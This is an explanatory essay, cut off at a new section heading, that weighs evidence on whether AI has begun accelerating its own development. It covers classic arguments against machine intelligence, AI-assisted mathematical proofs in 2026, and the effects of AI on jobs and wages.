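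The growth rate of AI companies' combined revenue can rise even when each company's growth rate stays the same. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. Whether the industry has really accelerated depends on how long Anthropic can keep growing tenfold.

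METR's figure and Epoch's can therefore both be right. The public trend is good evidence that industry-wide AI progress had not doubled in speed by September 2026, but weak evidence about what is happening inside one company.

### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from several universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would develop from assistants into autonomous developers, but disagreed about what would follow. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, possibly because company researchers see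 stronger models earlier, or because people who expect an intelligence explosion are more likely to join the companies that might cause one.

Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. If they are right, public information will become a less reliable guide to progress. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the acceleration METR measured, and 25 chosen experts cannot represent the whole field, so the arguments the study collected are more useful than its percentages.

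In September 2026 more than twenty researchers published a joint paper on the same question. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who have warned about AI for years, and two people who help to run AI companies, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The researchers wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects lasting months. Agreement across such a group is notable, but an extrapolation of task length is weak evidence about judgement, which the agents in the NeurIPS test lacked.

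METR's report led many observers to expect faster progress. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads. On that basis, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Thezvi changed his own forecast only slightly because he had expected something like this result.

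Todd extrapolates from the steep part of an S-curve, where the share climbed from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months. This is a weakness because the chart cannot show how hard the last tasks will be. By Thorstad's reasoning about bottlenecks, if people still did the last tenth of the work at their old speed, progress would be at most ten times as fast as before. That would be an enormous change, but people would still be part of the loop. OpenAI's public target is to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is later than Todd's date.

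Forecasts about AI in general remain much further apart. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026, well before METR's report. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Someone could consistently accept both that date and Todd's by believing that AI research is unusually easy to automate and that the rest of the economy will take decades. But that belief leaves little room for an intelligence explosion, because a superintelligence built in 2028 would presumably master other non-physical occupations, such as accountancy, before 2050.

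### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for a singularity in the wider economy instead of the laboratory. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* Nordhaus (2021) defined it as a point after which rapid improvement in computing and AI makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether this happens depends on how easily information can replace ordinary inputs such as labour, land and energy, which is the elasticity of substitution again, applied to the whole economy. If substitution is easy, people use so much more computing as it gets cheaper that its share of the economy rises, and growth speeds up. If it is hard, scarce inputs limit growth however cheap computing becomes.

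Nordhaus derived several signs of an approaching singularity from his model and found that most were absent from economic data. He calculated that the trends moving in the right direction would take on the order of a century to reach the level the model requires. The table applies three of his signs to more recent US data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Recent data |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth keeps rising | Output per hour grew by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year in the mid-2020s, within the normal range since 1945 |
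| Capital takes a growing share of income, approaching all of it | Labour's share of business output fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in late 2025 |
| Computers and software make up a growing share of capital | Rising, because of spending on data centres |

Output per hour takes 28 years to double at 2.5 per cent growth a year. If labour's share keeps falling at its average rate since 2000, it will reach zero in about 150 years, and much of the fall so far happened before AI could have caused it. The boom in data centres fits the third sign better than anything Nordhaus could have seen in 2021, but it shows only how much companies are investing in AI. By his tests, an economic singularity has not arrived and is not visibly close.

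These tests would be slow to detect an intelligence explosion that began inside a few companies. An AI company with revenue of $100 billion a year would account for about a third of one per cent of US output, so doubling its sales would barely change the national accounts. An AI system could make its developers twice as productive for years before statisticians noticed, and much longer if other firms were slow to change how they work. National statistics can therefore refute Musk's claim that the singularity is already here, if he meant that it has transformed the economy, but not Altman's more modest claim that the loop has started.

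## Is there anything in human intelligence that machines cannot reach?

Even if AI has begun to speed up its own development, the process could stall below the human level if people have some ability that no machine can acquire. Some arguments for such a limit concern what machines can do, and others concern what they can understand or feel. A singularity depends only on what machines can do, so they would not have to be conscious.

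### Performance without understanding

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about understanding in 1980. Someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this:

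1. A program works only on the form of symbols.
2. A mind grasps what symbols mean.
3. Working on the form of symbols is never enough to grasp their meaning.
4. Running a program is therefore never enough to produce a mind.

The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and leave the room. The person would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand any Chinese. His critics say that the person's head would then contain a second system, which does understand. No test can settle the dispute, because the answers are the same either way.

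Searle also pointed out that a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist William Rapaport replies that information is different, because a simulation of information processing can be real information processing. A simulated calculator, for example, gives real sums.

Whoever is right, Searle's argument does not limit how well a machine can perform, since it assumes that the room answers perfectly. If asked how to design a better chip, the room would give an excellent design. Searle also did not think that minds require anything beyond physics. Rapaport quotes him as accepting that our bodies, including our brains, are machines.

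In their 2017 paper *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes*, Adriana Braga and Robert Logan argued more broadly that human intelligence includes curiosity, imagination, emotion, purpose, values and humour as well as logic. They concluded that computers can't become smarter than people because computers have none of the qualities on this list other than logic.

One reply is that a machine can do what curiosity does without feeling curious. Curiosity makes an animal explore what it cannot yet predict. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, rewarded a program whenever it failed to predict what would happen next in a video game. With no other reward, it learned to get through about 30 per cent of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.*

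A machine can also pursue a purpose that people have given it, as chess programs do, so Braga and Logan's argument mostly concerns feelings. Their list also includes judgement, which does affect performance, and at Anthropic in late 2026 people still decided which experiments were worth doing. But a gap in current systems is not evidence that no machine could ever close it.

### Gödel's theorem

The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns what machines can do. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any formal system that covers basic arithmetic without contradicting itself cannot prove some true sentence. His example, usually called G, amounts to the claim that the system cannot prove G. If the system proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove G, which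 makes G true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose from 1989 used the theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A computer that proves theorems works like a formal system.
2. If the system never contradicts itself, it cannot prove its own G.
3. A human mathematician can see that this G is true.
4. No computer can therefore do everything the mathematician can.

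Gödel was more cautious than Lucas and Penrose. According to *The Code of Mathematics* (2018), he concluded only that either the mind surpasses every Turing machine (an idealised computer) or some problems in arithmetic are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas and Penrose claimed to have ruled out the second.

The third premise is the weakest. A mathematician can see only that G is true if the system is free of contradictions, and a computer can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the system has no contradictions. This would be hard to know about a program complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that the axioms on which Frege had tried to base arithmetic led to a contradiction.

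Penrose's later version of the argument reaches a weaker conclusion. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concludes that human mathematicians do not find truths by any method they could know to be sound. They might still be using a sound method that is too complicated to check, or one that occasionally goes wrong.

Alan Turing anticipated this reply before Lucas published. He noted that Gödel's theorem applies only if the machine must never make mistakes, and human mathematicians do make them. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* objects that machines with random errors are still subject to the same limits. This objection matters only if people are free of those limits, which is what Lucas and Penrose were trying to prove. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) adds that mathematicians also have to choose their starting assumptions.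 They do this fallibly and without formal rules, and the theorem does not show that a machine could not do the same.

Another objection is that Penrose's argument undermines itself. It relies on a recipe that takes the description of any machine and produces a sentence to defeat that machine. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that this recipe is itself an algorithm, although the argument is supposed to show that mathematicians do something no algorithm can. The objection implies that the argument contains a mistake but does not locate it. According to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), most philosophers and logicians find the argument not fully convincing but disagree about what is wrong with it.

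Even a sound version of the argument would not clearly rule out a singularity. A machine that could never prove its own G could still design a better machine. Penrose conjectured that the brain uses quantum effects to exceed the limits of ordinary computers. If he is right, engineers could try to build devices that use the same effects.

### Skills that nobody can write down

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human skill does not consist of following rules. A good driver does not work through a list of instructions, and a chess master sees at a glance which moves deserve attention. People know what matters in a situation because they have bodies and have grown up among other people. Anyone who tried to write all this down would need rules for when to apply each rule, then further rules for those. Dreyfus concluded that computers would never be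 skilled in the way people are, because they could only follow explicit rules.

Dreyfus was largely right about the programs of his time, which relied on facts and rules that people wrote by hand. But neural networks learn from examples by adjusting their connections, so nobody has to state the rules. Dreyfus took these networks seriously, and in 1988 he and his brother Stuart suggested that a network might need human needs, emotions and a humanlike body before it could generalise as people do.

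Chess also showed that a machine does not need human skill to win. As Dreyfus said, human masters consider few positions, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second and beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

If Dreyfus was right that human intelligence depends on having a body, the lack of one would limit what machines can do, most obviously in physical work and in jobs that depend on reading other people. It would do less to stop an intelligence explosion driven by software, because researchers do most AI work at a computer.

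### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith claim to have shown that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. Rapaport, who teaches at the same university as Smith, breaks down the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. In shortened form it runs:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software.
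2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
4. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is the singularity.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) base their case on a property of complex systems called non-ergodicity. They define a complex system as one that keeps changing, exchanges energy with its surroundings and behaves differently in different contexts. In a non-ergodic process, the average over one long history can differ from the average over many cases at a single moment.

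They illustrate this with a gamble described by Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the money grows by 5 per cent a round. But one win and one loss leave a player with 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, of the original sum, so a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average has grown about 130-fold, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 0.5 per cent of the starting money left.

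Machine learning relies on a similar assumption about averages. Developers measure a system's errors on past data and expect similar errors on new data, which is justified only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, so no set of training data can be adequate.

Rapaport rejects the first premise, arguing that AI researchers do not have to copy the brain. They only need to build a system whose abilities fall within the human range, and people manage with incomplete knowledge and inexact predictions. A self-driving car, for example, has to be at least as safe as a human driver, but its safety does not have to be provable.

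He also finds two claims in the third premise. One is that no known mathematics can model complex systems well enough, and the other is that no possible mathematics could. The argument requires the second claim, but the book mostly supports the first. Landgrebe and Smith compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport notes that they offer no comparable proof and rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

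Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain is physical, but they object that simulating it would require the equations and starting conditions for about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. That rules out a particle-by-particle copy, but Chalmers's emulation argument needs only an approximate one. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce just one brain's history and could not predict an open environment, but a person can't predict it either. A simulation that coped with the world as well as the original person would already be human-level AI.

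A further difficulty comes from their own definition of intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. Evolution produced this ability without a mathematical model, so engineers might also produce it without one, through search or training.

Landgrebe and Smith also make the testable prediction that machines will fail on sequences absent from their training material. They cite programming tests as evidence. When SWE-bench Pro came out, leading models scored about 23 per cent on it, compared with over 70 per cent on an older test whose answers had partly leaked into the training data. They acknowledge that the new test is also harder, and that flawed benchmarks do not prove machine intelligence impossible.

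Landgrebe and Smith's prediction already looks doubtful. Three days before the date on their paper, OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts. If a few of these contain correct proofs of new results, the model did more than repeat what it had read. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that they only claim machines will fail in open-ended situations, whereas mathematics follows strict rules. Much of AI research involves both, since programs follow strict rules but choosing what to try next is open-ended.

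If their argument is sound, there is a limit to how well machines can perform. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also conclude that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically either. But a singularity could happen without consciousness, and perhaps without anything they would call a will.

### A proof that learning is intractable

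The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest et al., 2024) that nobody could build human-level AI by machine learning in any reasonable time. They do not claim that it is impossible in principle, because they accept that human thought is a form of computation.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any learning method, present or future. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program that behaves like a person, but the program only has to choose plausible human behaviour somewhat more often than chance would. The researchers say that even this task is NP-hard, which means that, on a widely held assumption in computer science, no method can solve every case quickly. They conclude that any AI system built in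 the next few decades is extremely unlikely to resemble a human mind.

The proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. The task is to decide, from examples labelled 0 or 1, whether some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for learning from any examples. Running it on these examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance would solve the problem. Since the problem is hard, no such method can exist.

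Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that this rules out a fast method for learning from *any* examples. But Dr. Ingenia only has to learn from examples of human behaviour, which are far from arbitrary, as when human chess moves follow the rules of chess. Some data are unlearnable, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

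The same proof would show that machines cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, yet a neural network did so in 2012. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. The proof is mistaken because a problem that is hard in the worst case need not be hard in a particular case.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, and it might still turn out to be intractable. To prove that it is intractable, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the built-in tendencies that suit each learning method to some problems. Networks that process images, for example, have a structure that suits natural photographs.

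A repaired proof would establish a limit on performance only for machines that learn by imitating people. AlphaZero surpassed people at chess and Go without learning that way. Van Rooij and colleagues' result concerns how to make a machine humanlike, but a machine need not be humanlike to be better than people at designing AI.

### One scale or many?

Another objection is that machines can exceed people at particular tasks, but there is no general intelligence to explode. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued this in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to a summary quoted by Crivello in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, he argued that the brain is only one part of a larger system that includes the body, other people and culture, and that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits human intelligence.

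Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer, MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is that the world does not present people with all possible problems. It contains patterns, and some methods are better at finding them than others. One such method is Laplace's rule for a coin that may be biased:

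Probability that the next flip is heads = (heads so far + 1) / (all flips so far + 2)

The table compares this rule with two fixed guesses.

| Flips so far | Always guess 50% | Always guess 73% | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 heads | 50% | 73% | 83% |
| 150 heads, 75 tails | 50% | 73% | 67% |
| 1,000 heads | 50% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Heads and tails alternating, 16 flips | 50% | 73% | 50% |

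The 73 per cent guess is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin, and it also works for coins with any other bias. But the rule fails in the last row, where a person would notice the pattern and confidently expect heads. Yudkowsky concludes that methods can be more or less general in a world with patterns, even if none is best in every imaginable world. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, called the theorem trivial and was annoyed that Chollet had used it to draw conclusions about AI.

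Chollet's other examples are harder to dismiss. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he noted that children raised in the wild do not develop normal human intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that people have walked on the Moon and learned to fly aircraft, although evolution prepared them for neither. He thought that children need culture because it was always present as humans evolved, so their need for it is little evidence of what a designed machine would need.

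Culture explains most of the growth in human abilities. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", the wider ability to solve problems with tools such as technology. People today can do far more than people in 1500, mainly because they have better techne. Chollet could say that a clever machine on its own would be like a clever person in 1500.

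But an AI system can start from much of what people have written, use their tools and run as thousands of copies that share what they learn. Yudkowsky sees little practical difference between one powerful machine and a hundred that pursue the same goals. Machines can also build up knowledge of their own. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, while its successor AlphaGo Zero used none and was far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. However, Go provides instant feedback, while most real experiments take time and equipment. Chollet's argument is therefore better support for bottlenecks than for the "impossibility" in his title.

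In another 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any human. Kelly therefore rejected the idea of a single scale running from mice through people to machines, and considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

Many minds cannot be ranked by intelligence, because one may be better at arithmetic and another at conversation. But a machine can be better than people at everything a certain job requires. To set off an intelligence explosion, it would have to surpass AI researchers at programming, planning experiments and interpreting the results, but it could still be worse at unrelated tasks.

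*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), dated 1 April, parodies impossibility arguments by claiming to prove that machines can never become larger than humans. The parody works well against Kelly's argument that intelligence has several dimensions, because size does too. A tall, thin person is neither larger nor smaller in every respect than a short, heavy one, but a cargo ship is larger than both.

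Unlike size, however, intelligence has no agreed units. IQ does not provide them, because it only ranks people against each other. The average is 100, and a score of 145 means that someone did better than about 99.9 per cent of people, not that they are 45 per cent more intelligent than average. A score of 250 would correspond to about one person in 10²³, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so the scale cannot measure a mind far beyond the human range, let alone identify one a thousand times more intelligent.

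Thorstad's question about what a thousandfold increase in intelligence would mean can't be answered until forecasters say what they are measuring. Some recent models track software efficiency instead, which avoids what Ord calls the "extremely thorny" issue of how to measure intelligence. Kelly's objection is a good reason to distrust charts with a single line labelled "intelligence", but not a reason to think that machines can't outperform people at the work that matters.

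### The brain as an existence proof

The main positive argument, like Chalmers's emulation argument, starts from the fact that the brain is a physical object. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, uses about 20 watts and follows the same laws of physics as everything else, so a physical system with human abilities is possible. Many of the critics accept this starting point. Searle called the brain a machine, Landgrebe and Smith call themselves materialists, and van Rooij and colleagues grant that thought is computation.

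Nothing suggests that the brain is the best possible design. Evolution works through small changes, each of which must help an animal survive and reproduce, or at least not hurt its chances too much. Yudkowsky points out that natural selection never produced steel bones or wheels for limbs, though engineers use both steel and wheels. The brain also had to fit through the birth canal and run on the energy in a hunter-gatherer's food. Its neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, its signals travel at little more than 100 metres a second, and nobody can copy what one brain has learned into another. An artificial system would not have to share any of these limits.

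The argument does not show how much better than the brain a machine could be. The brain is still hard to beat on some measures, such as power use. A single H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain, and developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of such chips. Computers might reach human-level performance long before they are cheap enough to replace many researchers.

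The brain does not show that present methods will work, either. Large language models learn mostly from text, while a child learns from far fewer words and from years of acting in the world. Chollet thinks language models will never be truly intelligent but that other approaches to AI might be, according to Complexity Digest's *François Chollet on Deep Learning and the Meaning of Intelligence* (2024). Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread." The critics have not shown that machines must remain below the human level, but a method that could take them past it might be expensive, slow to find or very different from current methods.

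## Would machines that surpass human intelligence replace it?

Machines can surpass people at something without replacing them. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since 1997, yet the two players in the 2024 world championship match shared a $2.5 million prize fund, because spectators want to watch people play. Machines did replace people in chess analysis, where a grandmaster who wants to know the best move in a position now uses a computer instead of asking another grandmaster.

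Writers on the singularity use "replace" in at least four senses. Machines could outdo people at intellectual tasks, do their jobs, take over their authority to make decisions, or succeed humanity, perhaps by merging with it. Greater intelligence guarantees only the first. Employers also consider cost when deciding whether to replace workers, and a government can hand a decision to a machine even if a person would decide better.

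### Outdoing people at intellectual tasks

In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of difficult mathematics problems. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise.

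The ARC-AGI-3 test is closer to everyday learning. It puts a player into small, game-like environments without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules. People can solve all of the environments. The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent in March 2026 and 30 per cent in July. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published results for Astra with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages the model's memory. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used memory features designed by OpenAI.

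The lower score is the fair one to use when comparing the model with others, but the higher one is more relevant to whether machines can replace people, because an employer would use the whole system, including its memory features.

Mathematical proofs are better evidence than test scores because other people can check them. The table shows the status of the main claims in early December 2026.

| Claimed result | Source | Status |
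|---|---|---|
| Fluid equations (Navier–Stokes) can break down when an outside force acts | OpenAI's agents, September | Appears correct, but mathematicians have not fully vetted it |
| 722 manuscripts in many fields | An internal OpenAI model, October | Many have computer-checked proofs; OpenAI withdrew three and says others could contain errors |
| Fluid equations can break down without an outside force | Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with AI, November | In late November the authors had yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof needs |
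| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude, November | Computer-checked and certified; no peer-reviewed publication, and nobody fully understands the proof |

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution. It was the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few people thought it would be solved soon. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, forecasters with strong track records gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

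Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so someone must confirm that this statement expresses the hypothesis correctly. A day later, the two organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. The organisations used several independent checkers, and mathematicians have formally proved that two of these cannot accept a false proof.

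An error is therefore very unlikely, but the certificate does not cover the broader version of the hypothesis that Alpöge also claims. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each Millennium problem. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and two years of scrutiny, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

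The proof does not show that AI can do mathematics without people. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem. Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations, and Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse".

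Many mathematicians see this as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Chess players have used "centaur" in the same sense for decades. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament in which grandmasters could also use computers. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner rarely improved their play. The human partner's role in mathematics could disappear in the same way. It might last longer, though, because a chess program can test a strategy within hours, while a new approach to an open problem can take years to produce results.

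*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) argues that producing new mathematics may no longer be a significant bottleneck. Klainerman thinks the concepts behind a proof matter more than the proof. For example, Niels Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree, and mathematicians have largely forgotten his proof. Évariste Galois then used the symmetries of an equation's solutions to explain which equations can be solved this way, and his theory transformed algebra. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years AI will also be superhuman at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions, but Klainerman calls such predictions irresponsible.

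The Riemann proof came after Klainerman's essay, but it does not settle their disagreement. Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. In his preliminary review, he says the proof appears to draw on the full power of existing theories. It may also contain an idea as fruitful as Galois's, but nobody will know until people understand it.

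AI is much less impressive at work that can't be checked automatically. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A computer can easily reject thousands of bad proofs, but a couple can't compare wedding plans by trying each one.

Machines are also weak at physical skills. Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make a computer perform like an adult on an intelligence test than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought this was because movement had been refined over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and abstract reasoning over far less time. No robot on sale in 2026 can do a plumber's job in an unfamiliar house. The economics blog Noahpinion nevertheless argues that the current type of AI looks capable of mastering physical tasks.

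Machines also need far more examples than people do. A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train large language models on more than 10 trillion. A trained model can pick up a new game quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, but unlike a person, it usually forgets what it learned unless the surrounding software saves it.

### Doing people's jobs

Even a machine that is better than people at every task would not necessarily put them out of work. According to the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo published in 1817, total output is highest when each worker does the task for which they give up the least other output.

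Suppose a law firm needs one client interview and four written reports for each case. In an hour, an AI system can write 20 reports or conduct 10 interviews, while a person can write one report or conduct five interviews. The AI is better at both, but the firm gives up two reports for each interview the AI conducts and only a fifth of a report for each interview a person conducts.

| Hours available | Who does what | Cases completed |
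|---|---|---|
| 10 of AI | AI does everything | 33 |
| 10 of AI, 10 of people | People write reports, AI does the rest | 35 |
| 10 of AI, 10 of people | People interview, AI writes reports | 50 |
| 100 of AI, 10 of people | Only people can interview | 50 |
| 100 of AI, 10 of people | People interview, AI does the rest | 350 |

The firm completes 50% more cases if it employs people as interviewers, even though the AI is twice as good at interviewing. In the fourth row, the firm buys ten times as much AI and gains nothing, because it still has the same number of interviewers. Economists call a step that limits output in this way a weak link. If clients insist on talking to a person, or the law requires it, interviewers become the scarce resource and can ask for most of the fee. Their wages could still fall if all the former report writers retrained as interviewers.

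If AI can interview too, people always have something useful to do, but it may pay very little. A person's hour of interviews takes the AI half an hour, so the firm won't pay a person more than half the price of an hour of AI. That limit is $20 an hour while chips are scarce and an hour of AI costs $40, but it drops to $1 if the price of AI falls to $2. Whatever AI produces would also get cheaper, but housing and energy might not, since data centres compete with people for land and electricity. Todd roughly estimates that a chip that rents for $2 an hour can do the work of ten people, which would limit pay to 20 cents an hour for any job that AI could do completely.

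The table also shows how people could remain useful but become economically unimportant. Ten hours of human work add about 17 cases whether the firm has 10 or 100 hours of AI, but those cases are a third of the output with 10 hours of AI and only 5 per cent with 100. The economist Pascual Restrepo reached a similar conclusion for a whole economy in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). If AI can do every kind of work, then as compute grows, wages approach the cost of the compute that would do the same job, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

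Horses show what can happen to workers when machines do their work more cheaply. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but tractors had made its work worth less than its feed. Unlike horses, people can own the machines and vote on how to share the proceeds. Whether human workers would suffer from cheap AI therefore depends on who owns it and who controls the government, as well as on what it can do.

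The labour market of 2026 is a long way from the last row of the table. Software development is a good place to look for weak links, because programmers took up AI early. In research that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent. The number of software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Making programming alone 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30 per cent if programming made up 36 per cent of the work. Testing, reviewing and deciding what users want could account for the rest of the work. The weaker growth in downloads suggests another limit, since people have only so much time to try new programs.

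The best-known evidence that AI is already replacing workers comes from Stanford. In their August 2026 update, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement, but employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. In the original 2025 study, which used payroll records, the losses were concentrated in jobs where AI tends to automate work rather than assist with it. The researchers suggested that AI can replace knowledge from books more easily than know-how from experience, which older workers have. Other causes are hard to rule out, because technology companies also overhired during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose.

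Other studies found almost no effect on the labour market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), they reported no effect on either and ruled out an average change of more than 1 per cent. In October 2025, Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption in the mix of American jobs since ChatGPT's release nearly three years earlier.

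These results are compatible, because a fall in the hiring of beginners in a few occupations barely changes a national average, and the Danish data cover 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were weaker. Noahpinion gives a reason not to extrapolate from small effects. Electrification and computerised machinery did little for an industry until they became good enough to be worth adopting, then raised its productivity quickly. If AI follows this pattern, it could transform one occupation after another while the national figures change slowly. Employers who stop hiring beginners may also run short of experienced workers later.

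### Taking over decisions

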